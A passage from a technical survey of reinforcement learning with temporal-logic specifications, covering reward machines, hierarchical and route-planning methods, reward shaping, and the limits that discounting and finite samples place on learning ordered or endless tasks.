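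The imagined experiences are valid because the probability of arriving in s′ depends only on s and a, not on the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. CRM speeds up learning without changing the objective, so it can't weaken the requirement that the steps happen in order.

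CRM only works with algorithms that can learn from experience their current policy did not produce. Q-learning can do this, but proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method, learns from its own recent runs and cannot use the imagined steps directly. CRM also requires more computation because it makes one update per machine state at each step, which is up to 1,024 updates for ten sub-goals that can be completed in any order.

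CRM helps most when the agent can accidentally do in one stage what it will need to do in another. It helps less if the environment enforces the order. For example, if customer-service software refuses to open a record before authentication, an agent that tries too early only gets an error message. CRM can relabel that attempt as if the reward machine were already in the state "authenticated", but the relabeled experience still contains an error instead of an open record.

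An earlier version, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate value function for each machine state. When the values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In a test with moving coloured balls, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed a larger network.

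Olivieri and colleagues combine CRM, which reuses experience as if the agent were at a different stage of the task, with hindsight experience replay, which reuses it as if the agent had a different goal. If a robot should have picked up a box at one location but ended up at another, the method stores the run as a success for the location it reached. The software can change the goal this way because the first-order formulas described earlier contain the target's coordinates as constants. In tests on continuous control tasks, the combination improved on CRM alone, and adapting hindsight replay to the specification was essential for complex goals.

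### One policy per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains a separate policy for each transition between machine states, such as "get coffee" or "go to the office", and a high-level policy that chooses which transition to attempt next. Each low-level policy gets a bonus when it causes its transition, so it receives feedback long before the agent completes the whole task. If the agent has to bring both coffee and mail, the high-level policy can learn to send the agent for whichever is closer first.

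The weakness is that each low-level policy learns to finish its own part as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose there are two coffee machines. One is 3 steps from the agent but 12 from the office, while the other is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The "get coffee" policy goes to the nearer machine because it earns its bonus two steps sooner, so the whole delivery takes 15 steps instead of 9. With a deadline of 12 steps, the agent fails every time, although it could easily meet the deadline by using the other machine.

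The high-level policy can't correct this, because it can choose "get coffee" but not which coffee machine to use. The designer can solve the problem by giving the state machine a separate state for coffee from each coffee machine, so that HRM trains a policy for each. To do this, the designer has to know in advance which details of a sub-goal will matter.

HRM can therefore settle on a worse route, but it still enforces the order of the steps. The bonuses train only the low-level policies. The high-level policy learns from the machine's own reward, which the agent earns only by delivering the coffee.

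Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments: the office, with four tasks and 60 repetitions; a Minecraft-like grid and the moving balls, each with ten tasks on ten maps; and the cheetah robot. In the first three, HRM usually learned faster at the start, but CRM overtook it and reached better policies. Both did better than a learner that received only the machine's state. That learner made almost no progress on the Minecraft-like grid, which has longer tasks and rarer rewards.

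When the cheetah robot ran back and forth, CRM completed about nine laps per run and HRM about six. The robot trained with CRM slowed down before each turning point, while the one trained with HRM arrived at full speed and overshot. In another task, the robot had to pass five points in a line, with a large reward only at the last. HRM reached the end in fewer than 90 steps. CRM took about 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable, because imagining a later stage brings no reward while the robot is still far from the last point. HRM lost little by ignoring later points, since running fast towards one point is also a good way to reach the next.

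### Potentials computed from the machine

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but someone has to choose the potentials. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute them from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small environment in which the agent can make any event happen in one step, and compute the value v of each machine state. For the office task with γ = 0.9, u₁ has a value of 1 because the reward is one event away, and u₀ has a value of 0.9 because it is two events away. The end states have a value of 0.

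It would be natural to set Φ = v, so that the potential rises as the agent makes progress. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead define Φ = −v and state that the minus sign encourages progress. Working out the rewards for the office with each sign gives a different picture. The table shows the total reward for a step, including the 1 for delivery:

| Step | Reward with Φ = v | Reward with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|
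| Wander without coffee | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fetch the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wander with coffee | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deliver the coffee | 0 | 2 |

With Φ = v, fetching the coffee has a higher immediate reward than wandering, and breaking a decoration has the lowest of all. With Φ = −v, wandering has a higher immediate reward than fetching the coffee, and breaking a decoration has a higher one still. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this version rewards breaking decorations. Both versions have the same optimal policies, but only Φ = v guides the agent in the intended direction at each step.

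Even so, this shaping sped up both Q-learning and CRM in the two grid environments. The starting values in the Q-table may explain this. Toro Icarte and colleagues set every entry to 2, well above the true values, which are at most 1. Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the starting values. With Φ = −v, the agent behaves as if its entries started at 1.1 and 1.0, much closer to the true values. With Φ = v, they would start at 2.9 and 3.0, and the agent would need more experience to correct them. If the table started at 0, Φ = v would be the better choice.

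The potentials made HRM worse in the grid environments and did not help any method in the continuous ones. They depend only on the machine's state, so an agent gets no credit for moving closer to the coffee.

These potentials must drop to 0 at the deadline to meet Grześ's condition for final states. Otherwise, with Φ = v, an agent still holding the coffee after n steps keeps γⁿ in reward, almost as much as it would earn by delivering at the last moment.

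### Partial credit for coming close

A learner gets more guidance if the reward also reflects how close it came to each sub-goal. The compiler for SPECTRL, the specification language described earlier, generates such a reward automatically. Jothimurugan and colleagues have the designer supply a score for each condition, such as 1 minus the distance to a target. The compiler builds a monitor, a state machine that also stores numbers. If a run completes the task, its reward is the lowest of the stored scores, so it reflects the weakest part of the run. If a run stops short, its reward is

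c + 2C(d − D) + L,

where c is the best score the run achieved for moving on from its last stage, and d is the number of that stage. D is the number of the final stage, C is an upper limit on the size of c, and L is a lower limit on the reward for a completed run.

The earlier robot moves on a line from 0 to 10 metres and must come within 1 metre of station A, at 4 metres, and then of station B, at 9 metres. In a simplified monitor, the robot is in stage 0 before it reaches A, stage 1 after it reaches A, and stage 2 after it then reaches B. So D = 2, and C = 8 and L = 0 are valid limits. A run that gets no closer to A than 2 metres has c = 1 − 2 = −1 and a reward of −1 − 32 = −33. A run that reaches A but stops 1.5 metres from B has c = −0.5 and a reward of −0.5 − 16 = −16.5. A run that completes the task has a reward above 0.

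The term 2C(d − D) is large enough that a run that reaches a later stage always earns more than one that stays in an earlier stage, however close the second run came to moving on. Going to B first earns no credit for B. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one run earns more than another under the unshaped reward, it also earns more under the shaped reward. In a deterministic environment, where a policy produces a single run, the best policy therefore stays the best.

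When outcomes are random, policies are compared by their average reward, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose one policy completes the task in 45% of runs, scoring 0.2, and stops 2 metres from A in the rest, scoring −33. Its average reward is 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.55 × 33 ≈ −18.1. Another policy always visits A and then stops 1.5 metres from B, which earns −16.5 every time. This second policy has the higher average shaped reward, although it never completes the task.

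A simulated robot moved on a plane for up to 40 steps. The seven specifications ranged from reaching one point while avoiding an obstacle to visiting five points in sequence. Training reached a success rate close to 100% in all five repetitions on the five simpler specifications, and in four of the five repetitions on the two longest. Without the shaping for unfinished runs, the learning algorithm made no progress unless it happened to try a policy that completed the task, which was a particular problem for the long sequences. Two other methods also did badly on these sequences, but their policies had no memory of the stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

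In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give partial credit at every step instead of once per run. Their labelling function assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts to 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). Formulas combine these numbers by the same minimum and maximum rules as robustness scores. As the run goes on, a monitor updates the value of the whole formula, multiplies it by a weight, and gives the result to the agent as a reward. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor withholds all positive reward for the rest of the run.

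They compared this graded monitor with a true-or-false monitor and with the environments' own hand-written rewards in 12 standard test environments. The measure was task completion, a separate score from 0 to 100% that they averaged over all training runs, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result. The table shows half of the environments:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
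|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Pendulum | 74% | 45% | 72% |
| Mountain Car | 40% | 37% | 42% |
| Taxi | 71% | 47% | 53% |
| Frozen Lake | 59% | 62% | 59% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61% | 27% | 29% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, often by a wide margin where the agent controls continuous movement, but the hand-written reward was best in nine. Adalat and Belardinelli limited the monitors to what the agent could observe, while some hand-written rewards use other information. The results also provide little evidence about specifying the order of steps. The specification for the pole on the cart, for example, requires the agent to stay at a target position and keep the pole balanced. In Taxi, the agent has to pick up a passenger before dropping them off, but the environment enforces that order.

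A reward for partial satisfaction at every step can make it worthwhile to skip a required step. Suppose an agent starts on square 5 of a line from 0 to 10 and has to visit A, on square 0, and then B, on square 10. The specification is F(a ∧ F b), with a and b measuring closeness, so that a = 0.9 one square away from A. The agent receives the value of the formula after each of 20 moves:

- If it goes to A and then to B, it earns 0.5 for each of the first ten moves, then 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 1 for each of the last six. The total is 14.0.
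- If it turns round one square before A and then goes to B, it earns 0.5 for eight moves, then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.9 for the last nine. The total is 14.2.

The second run earns more because it collects partial credit sooner, even though it never visits A and the agent had time to do the task properly. Completing the task earns more only if the agent has 23 or more moves. If the event is authenticating a customer, a 90% match is not good enough.

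Graded monitors can also get the order of steps wrong. Adalat and Belardinelli give some of the update rules for the formula ¬a U (a ∧ F b), which requires a and then b. As printed, the rules combine the current value of a with the highest value of b since the run began. They therefore score the part a ∧ F b as 1 on the trace "b, a" and 0 on the trace "a, b", the reverse of what the formula requires. This may be a slip in the presentation, since Adalat and Belardinelli also prove that a monitor's value always matches the formula's. Running an implementation on these two traces would show whether it has the same error.

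A designer can keep the partial credit without changing the optimum by using the graded value as a potential. The agent then receives the reward of 1 at the deadline, plus shaping based on changes in the graded value. The agent's state must include the numbers that the monitor stores, and the potential must be 0 at the end. In the example with A and B, turning round early would earn nothing overall.

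More recent experiments suggest that, for an ordered task, memory may matter more than partial credit. Bozkurt and colleagues used five simulated control environments, including robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, one measured position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. They trained agents with reward machines for 400,000 steps and compared them with agents that received the robustness score as a reward at every step. For memory, the agents rewarded with the robustness score had either a recurrent network or a window of 5, 50 or 500 past observations.

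The agents with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% and did better than the others in every environment except one with a robot arm, where the results were similar. The gap grew when the position also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Bozkurt and colleagues also compared a version of their machine with graded transitions to one with only true-or-false transitions. The two satisfied the specification about equally often, but the graded version usually did so by a larger margin. The agents with and without machines differed in both reward and memory, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

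### Planning a route through the sub-goals

A specification may allow more than one route, and the easiest first step may lead to a dead end. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this situation called DiRL, which turns a SPECTRL specification into a graph. Each node is a sub-goal region, and each edge is the subtask of reaching the next region without breaking a safety condition. Completing any path from the start to a final node satisfies the specification, so the problem becomes finding the path the agent is most likely to complete.

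The tutorial by the same group uses a warehouse robot that starts in region A, has to visit either corner C₁ or corner C₂, and must then reach B. Suppose the trained policies for the four edges succeed with these probabilities:

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A to C₁ | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| C₁ to B | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| A to C₂ | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| C₂ to B | 0.30 | 1.204 |

The route through C₁ succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the route through C₂ with probability 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A learner that gets the same partial credit for either corner would probably settle on C₂, because it is easier to reach, and then struggle to get to B. DiRL compares whole routes by giving each edge a length equal to the negative logarithm of its success probability, so that adding lengths corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The best route is then the shortest, which Dijkstra's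 algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can search for.

DiRL does not know the costs in advance, so it trains the policies as the search needs them:

1. It trains policies from A to C₁ and from A to C₂ and estimates how often each succeeds.
2. C₂ has the lowest cost so far, so DiRL trains a policy from C₂ to B. The route to B now costs 1.255.
3. C₁, at 0.223, is cheaper than that, so DiRL trains a policy from C₁ to B. This lowers the cost of reaching B to 0.328.
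4. B is now the cheapest node left, so the search ends and the agent uses the route through C₁.

If the policy from A to C₁ had succeeded in only 25% of runs, DiRL would never have trained the policy from C₁ to B, because no route through C₁ could succeed more often than the route through C₂. DiRL also trains each policy from the states where the previous policy ends. A policy trained from random points in C₁ might fail if the robot always enters at the same edge.

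DiRL learned five increasingly long specifications in a simulated building with 16 rooms. None of the competing methods, which included SPECTRL's own compiler, QRM and HRM, got beyond the second specification. The amount of experience DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. DiRL also learned to pick up a block with a robot arm and place it at a target by following a sequence of sub-goals, which were to get near the block, hold it, lift it and reach the target. The other methods were ineffective on this task.

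HRM also trains a policy for each transition, and it did well on the cheetah robot's line of five points. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that it failed in the building because its high-level policy learns by trial and error instead of planning. DiRL had the advantage of restarting the simulation from any state it had seen before, which is usually impossible with a physical robot. Without restarts, the agent has to replay its earlier policies to get back to each sub-goal, which takes more steps.

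The product of the edge probabilities is a lower bound on the chance that the agent satisfies the specification, because a run that fails on the planned route may still succeed on another. DiRL searches for the route with the highest bound, but it does not guarantee an optimal policy because it uses one route for all starting points in a region. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start on the left or right side of A, and reaches the corner on its own side in 90% of runs but the other corner in only 30%. If B is easy to reach from both corners, either fixed route succeeds in about 60% of runs, while always going to the corner on the starting side would succeed in about 90%.

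As with HRM, each policy is also trained only to reach its own region, so it may arrive at a point that makes the next subtask harder. Neither flaw changes the order of the subtasks, because every path in the graph follows that order and DiRL gives no credit for a route that stops halfway.

A deadline for the whole task needs extra care because the edge probabilities do not include how long each subtask takes. The designer can give each edge its own time limit, but this rules out some runs that meet the overall deadline. If a deadline of 40 steps is split into two limits of 20, a run that takes 25 steps to reach the corner and 10 more to reach B counts as a failure in training, even though it finishes five steps early.

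## Tasks with no deadline: what discounting and finite data rule out

A task without a deadline has no last step at which to reward the agent for satisfying the specification. A robot that has to visit A and then B may still succeed after a million steps without doing so, and a robot that has to patrol forever never finishes. For some of these tasks, no discounted reward gives the right optimal policies in every environment. Nor can any learning algorithm guarantee a good policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

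### Orders over an endless run

Without a deadline, most of the formulas for "a before b" fall into this group. The sequence formula, F(a ∧ F b), can come true at any step, so no finite part of a run refutes it. The precedence formula, ¬b W a, cannot be confirmed while neither event has happened, because b may still come first.

For recurring tasks, no finite number of steps is enough to determine whether the robot satisfies the specification. A designer might write "visit A and then B, forever" as G F(a ∧ F b). Over an endless run, this formula is true exactly when the robot visits both A and B infinitely often, because every visit to A is then followed by a later visit to B.

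With three stations, the same pattern fails to specify the order. The formula G F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) is true of a robot that goes round the wrong way, A, C, B, A, C, B and so on, because after every A there is a later B and after that a later C. To fix the direction, the designer needs a rule for each leg of the patrol:

F a ∧ G(a → (¬c U b)) ∧ G(b → (¬a U c)) ∧ G(c → (¬b U a)).

### When an automaton accepts an endless run

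An automaton for finite runs accepts or rejects a run according to the state in which the run ends. For endless runs, researchers use the Büchi condition. They mark some transitions as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. (Some versions mark states instead.) The patrol between A and B needs two states, "A next" and "B next". The transition back to "A next" when the robot reaches B is accepting, so the automaton accepts a run with infinitely many completed laps. For "eventually A, then B", the automaton moves to a state "done" once the task is complete and takes an accepting loop there forever.

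Some tasks can be expressed by a Büchi automaton only if it is nondeterministic, meaning that it can guess. One example is F G docked, the task of eventually docking and then staying docked forever. An automaton with three states can express it by guessing when the final stay begins. It starts in "roaming" and may jump to "committed" at any time. In "committed", every step at the dock is accepting, and the first step away from the dock leads permanently to "failed".

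A Büchi automaton is limit-deterministic if it makes no guesses after entering the part that contains its accepting transitions. Training can treat the jump into that part as an extra action, which changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe the jump as a guess about the future. The agent cannot take it back during a run but can guess differently in the next one. With unrestricted guessing, the right choice might depend on events that have not happened yet, which no policy has access to.

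### Two counterexamples to an early reward

The first attempt to turn such a condition into rewards was *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014). It translated the formula into a different machine, a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of sets of states, (G₁, B₁), (G₂, B₂) and so on. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues defined a separate reward for each pair, positive in G and negative in B. According to their theorem, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, maximizing the reward for one of the pairs will find such a policy, provided γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

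*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed with two counterexamples that this is false. The first has four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner, both neighbouring cells are good, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The task is to settle forever in either good cell without entering the forbidden one. The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. An agent that goes once and then rests always succeeds.

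But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two good cells. An agent trained on one pair's reward leaves the other good cell if it lands there, and risks moving into the forbidden corner. With p = 0.5, the best policy for either reward succeeds in only two thirds of runs.

In the second counterexample, a safe action always satisfies the formula, while a risky one succeeds with probability p. When p is above 0.5, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action, because the reward depends on how often the agent reaches good states, while the formula requires only that it keeps reaching them. Changing the automaton is not enough to prevent this. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a version with a Büchi automaton. Action A leads to an accepting state every second step. Action B leads, with probability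 0.9, to a path that visits an accepting state at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per accepting state and γ = 0.99, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 90, so the agent accepts a 10% chance of failure for more frequent reward.

### The coin flip and the slow route

Discounting causes trouble even when the agent has to reach a goal only once. Jothimurugan and colleagues use an environment with four states. From s₀, the first action leads to the goal, s₁, with probability 0.5 and to a dead end, s₃, otherwise. The second action leads to a waiting state, s₂, from which the agent moves to s₁ with probability ε at each step. The agent never leaves s₁ or s₃. The specification is "eventually s₁", which the first action satisfies with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1 for any ε > 0.

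Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in s₁. The expected returns are:

- coin flip: γ / (2(1 − γ))
- slow route: εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

With ε = 0.001, the slow route takes about 1,000 steps on average, and the returns for different discount factors are:

| γ | Coin flip | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 | 499.3 |
| 0.9999 | 4,999.5 | 9,089.9 |

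At γ = 0.99, the optimal policy flips the coin and fails half the time. The slow route is better only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε), which here is about 0.99900. A designer who knows ε can choose γ above this threshold, but in RL the transition probabilities are unknown. For any fixed γ below 1, a small enough ε makes the coin flip the better choice.

A penalty for entering s₃ would solve the problem in this environment, but only because the designer knows that s₃ is the dead end. In another environment with the same states, s₂ could be the dead end and s₃ the slow route.

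A reward machine whose only input is whether the agent is at the goal cannot solve the problem either. Let G be the return it gives for reaching the goal at the first step and staying there, and N the return for never reaching it. As ε approaches 0, the return of the slow route approaches N, because discounting leaves a very late arrival with almost no effect on the return. For the slow route to have a higher return than the coin flip for every ε, we need N ≥ ½G + ½N, and therefore N ≥ G. The machine would then have to give an agent that never reaches the goal at least as high a return as one that reaches it at the first step and stays there.

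In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved the general result that, for some LTL specifications, no reward machine with discounting has the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities, provided the reduction leaves the environment unchanged. A reward machine's memory lets it represent the order of steps, but it does not remove this limitation.

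### What a million samples cannot settle

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that learning to satisfy the formula without rewards cannot provide the usual probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee either. For any tolerance and any failure probability δ the user chooses, a PAC algorithm finds a policy within that tolerance of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on the tolerance, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

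The proof uses two environments. Both have a start state g and two states, h and q, that the agent cannot leave, and the task is to reach h eventually. In the first environment, action x moves the agent from g to h with probability p, and action y moves it from g to q with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. In the second environment, x and y are swapped. An agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, and one that always takes the wrong action never does.

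The agent can tell the twins apart only after it has left g. With p = 10⁻⁸ and a million samples, the chance that it leaves g is at most 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, its experience is the same in both environments, so it has to guess. Any guessing rule is right at most half the time in at least one of the twins, so the agent's overall confidence there is at most about 50.5%. Mixing the two actions equally does not help, because that policy reaches h only half the time in both environments.

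For a failure probability δ below ½, the number of samples N must satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

Reaching 90% confidence takes about 161 million samples when p = 10⁻⁸ and about 16 billion when p = 10⁻¹⁰. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies it. Any other formula has an endless trace that keeps repeating the same events, and the verdict can still change after any number of repetitions. For precedence, this is the trace on which nothing happens. It satisfies ¬b W a, but if b occurred at any step, it would break the rule. If entering q counts as b and nothing else counts as an event, following the rule means avoiding q, and the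 twins pose the same problem. For the sequence formula, the trace starts with a and nothing happens afterward, but a later b would satisfy the formula. In this case, the agent does a before it reaches g, and entering h counts as b.

The converse also holds. If a formula is finitary, the designer can treat H as a deadline, and PAC algorithms exist for the resulting standard problem. A PAC guarantee is therefore possible for finitary formulas and no others.

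Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms in the twin environments, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their respective colleagues, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. They counted how many samples each algorithm needed to find a policy within 0.1 of the optimum in 90% of attempts, and the number rose steeply as p fell. The theoretical minimum rises from about 15 to about 1,600 samples over this range.

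The theorem is not an argument for going back to hand-written rewards, because average reward over an endless run has the same problem, as Yang and colleagues point out. Discounted reward avoids it by giving almost no weight to the distant future. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), a follow-up by the same three researchers, shows that an objective is learnable if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance. For discounted reward with γ = 0.99 and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, H = 459 is enough for a tolerance of 0.01. No H works for "eventually h", because two runs can be identical for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1.

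### Discounting only the successes

The expected reward can come close to the satisfaction probability if the reward does not penalize waiting. Hahn and colleagues add a final state to the product of the environment and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. Each accepting transition leads to this state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1, and the agent tries to reach it. A run that takes accepting transitions forever reaches it with probability 1, while a run that takes k of them and then fails reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For any fixed k, this second probability approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1.

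They tested the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states and confirmed the learned satisfaction probabilities using a program with full access to each model. One model has two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure, and the second has none until it reaches a successful ending. Q-learning rated the chains as equally good when ζ was too low and chose the second once ζ was high enough.

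Voloshin and colleagues get the same effect with eventual discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1 in each accepting state, and the discount factor applies only there, so time spent elsewhere doesn't reduce the return. In the four-state example with γ = 0.99, the coin flip is now worth 50 and the slow route 100, for any ε above 0. Eventual discounting also ranks A and B correctly in their earlier example, with A worth 100 and B worth 90.

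They prove that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, the satisfaction probability of the resulting policy is below the best possible by at most

2m log(1/γ),

where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, in runs that eventually fail. In the four-state example, failing runs never visit the goal, so m is 0 and every γ works. But m can be large. Suppose a patrol robot can take a safe route, on which 10% of runs fail at the start and the rest continue forever, or a fast route, on which it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck on each lap. On the fast route, it is certain to get stuck eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. With γ = 0.999, however, the fast route has a scaled value of about 0.909 and the safe route 0.9, so the optimal policy takes the fast route. With γ = 0.9999, the values are about 0.5 and 0.9, and it takes the safe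 one. The right γ again depends on probabilities that the designer does not know. Hahn and colleagues' method gives the same scores if ζ takes the place of γ.

Not discounting the waiting time also makes the values harder to learn. In the dead end s₃, Q-learning keeps updating the state's value to 0 plus that same value. An entry that starts at 1 therefore stays at 1, and the coin flip looks as good as the slow route. Starting the table at 0 avoids the error in this example. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) studies when the equation for the values has only one solution, and *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) studies whether repeated updates reach it.

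Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues avoid this by discounting everywhere, but much less outside the accepting states. They use a factor of γ_B in accepting states and γ elsewhere, with a reward of 1 − γ_B for each accepting state. A policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided γ does so faster. In the four-state example, the coin flip has a value of 0.495 and the slow route 0.089 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9999, the values are 0.50 and 0.91. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues prove that this objective is PAC-learnable for fixed factors. This does not contradict the theorem about LTL, because a policy that is nearly optimal for the fixed factors may still be poor for the formula.

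Rewards for accepting visits are also sparse. Voloshin and colleagues therefore used counterfactual replay, as in CRM, and extended it to the automaton's jumps. They also adapted it to PPO by generating complete alternative runs with different starting states and jumps. This sped up learning considerably in tests that included a grid world, a version of Pac-Man and a point that had to move back and forth between two zones, but not in a driving simulator. They judged the final policies by their behaviour, because measuring the satisfaction probability of an endless task in a continuous environment is an open problem.

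### Changing what the formula means

The designer can also change the task so that the distant future matters less, most simply by adding a deadline. Suppose the agent in the twin environments has 1,000 steps to reach h, and p is 10⁻⁸. Even the right action then succeeds with a probability of only about 0.00001, so the wrong action is within 0.00001 of the optimum. The deadline makes the task learnable because the choice of action now hardly affects the probability of success.

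Discounted LTL reduces the weight of later events gradually. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, attach a discount factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator, and a run then has a score between 0 and 1:

- F p scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G p scores 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if it never does.
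- φ ∧ ψ has the lower of the two scores.

The score for the sequence formula, F(a ∧ F b), is λʲ, where j is the first step at which b holds at or after an a, so an agent scores higher by completing the sequence sooner. Alur and colleagues prove that PAC algorithms exist for every formula of this logic. If all the operators have the same λ, a reward machine can compute the score, and some optimal policy needs only finite memory. If the operators have different values of λ, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

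The learning guarantee applies to the discounted meaning of the formula, which can differ greatly from the original. In the four-state example with λ = 0.99, the coin flip scores 0.495 and the slow route about 0.089, so discounted LTL favors the coin flip, as ordinary discounting does. Discounted LTL also penalizes late violations less. For a rule that must always hold, a first violation at step 100 gives a score of 0.63, and one at step 500 gives 0.99. A policy with a 10⁻⁸ chance of breaking the rule at each step scores about 0.999999, although it is certain to break the rule eventually. This is reasonable if delay is harmful or the system is unlikely to run that long. It is a poor fit for a rule such as "authenticate first", because a later breach does just as much harm.

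### Knowing something about the environment

If the original meaning has to stay, the algorithm needs information that rules out the worst environments. The most common assumption is a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose the bound is 0.001. If an action in g could lead anywhere else, the chance of taking it 6,905 times without leaving would be below 0.1%, so an agent that observes this can conclude with high confidence that the action always stays in g. In the twin environments, such a bound fixes the smallest possible p and therefore the number of samples needed. Jothimurugan and colleagues also list algorithms that assume the designer knows which transitions are possible. This is plausible for software with documented behaviour but less so for a robot in a busy building.

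Other algorithms need a limit on how long success takes. When the task is to reach a goal, one measure of this time is the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the goal in runs that reach it. It is about 1,001 steps for the slow route in the four-state example. If the designer knows this figure, a time limit of 10,010 steps cuts off at most a tenth of the successful runs, because the average would be higher if more of them took longer than that. For LTL in general, *A PAC Learning Algorithm For LTL And Omega-regular Objectives In Mdps* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time, which measures how quickly a policy settles into satisfying the objective. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the relevant parameters.

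Two papers from 2026 extended these guarantees to games without removing the assumptions. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* applies the expected conditional distance to games in which players take turns. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* covers games in which players move at the same time. For endless games, the second paper relies on an assumption that limits the effective horizon to the number of states divided by a probability p_T. The bound on the number of sampled runs grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so halving p_T can make the bound 16 times as high.

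The alternative is to give up the fixed number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes an algorithm that works in stages, each with its own PAC guarantee and a smaller chance of error than the one before. The chances of error add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong. After some stage the algorithm produces only optimal policies, though the user cannot tell when that stage has come. Methods for reaching a goal can also be used for LTL, so this result extends to ordered tasks.

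Average reward offers a similar guarantee in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates any LTL formula into a reward machine for which the policies that maximize average reward are also optimal for the formula. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues developed a method for agents that learn in one continuous run without resets, and found it more effective than methods based on discounting. The method requires an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a specification that no finite beginning can spoil. The second condition allows the patrol between A and B, since a bad first hour does not matter if the robot patrols properly afterwards, but it rules out precedence, because opening one record too early breaks the rule for good.

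### How much the limits matter in practice

The learnability theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but an algorithm may still find an excellent policy in a particular one, as Hahn and colleagues' algorithm did in their 21 models. They could confirm this because they knew the exact transition probabilities, which a designer in a real application usually does not know.

Many procedures, such as a support conversation or a robot's delivery, have a limit on steps or time, so the theorem does not apply to them. By sampling complete runs, testers can estimate how often the finished policy keeps the order. The conflict with discounting is more common because it can also arise in short tasks, as with the risky shortcut to the office.

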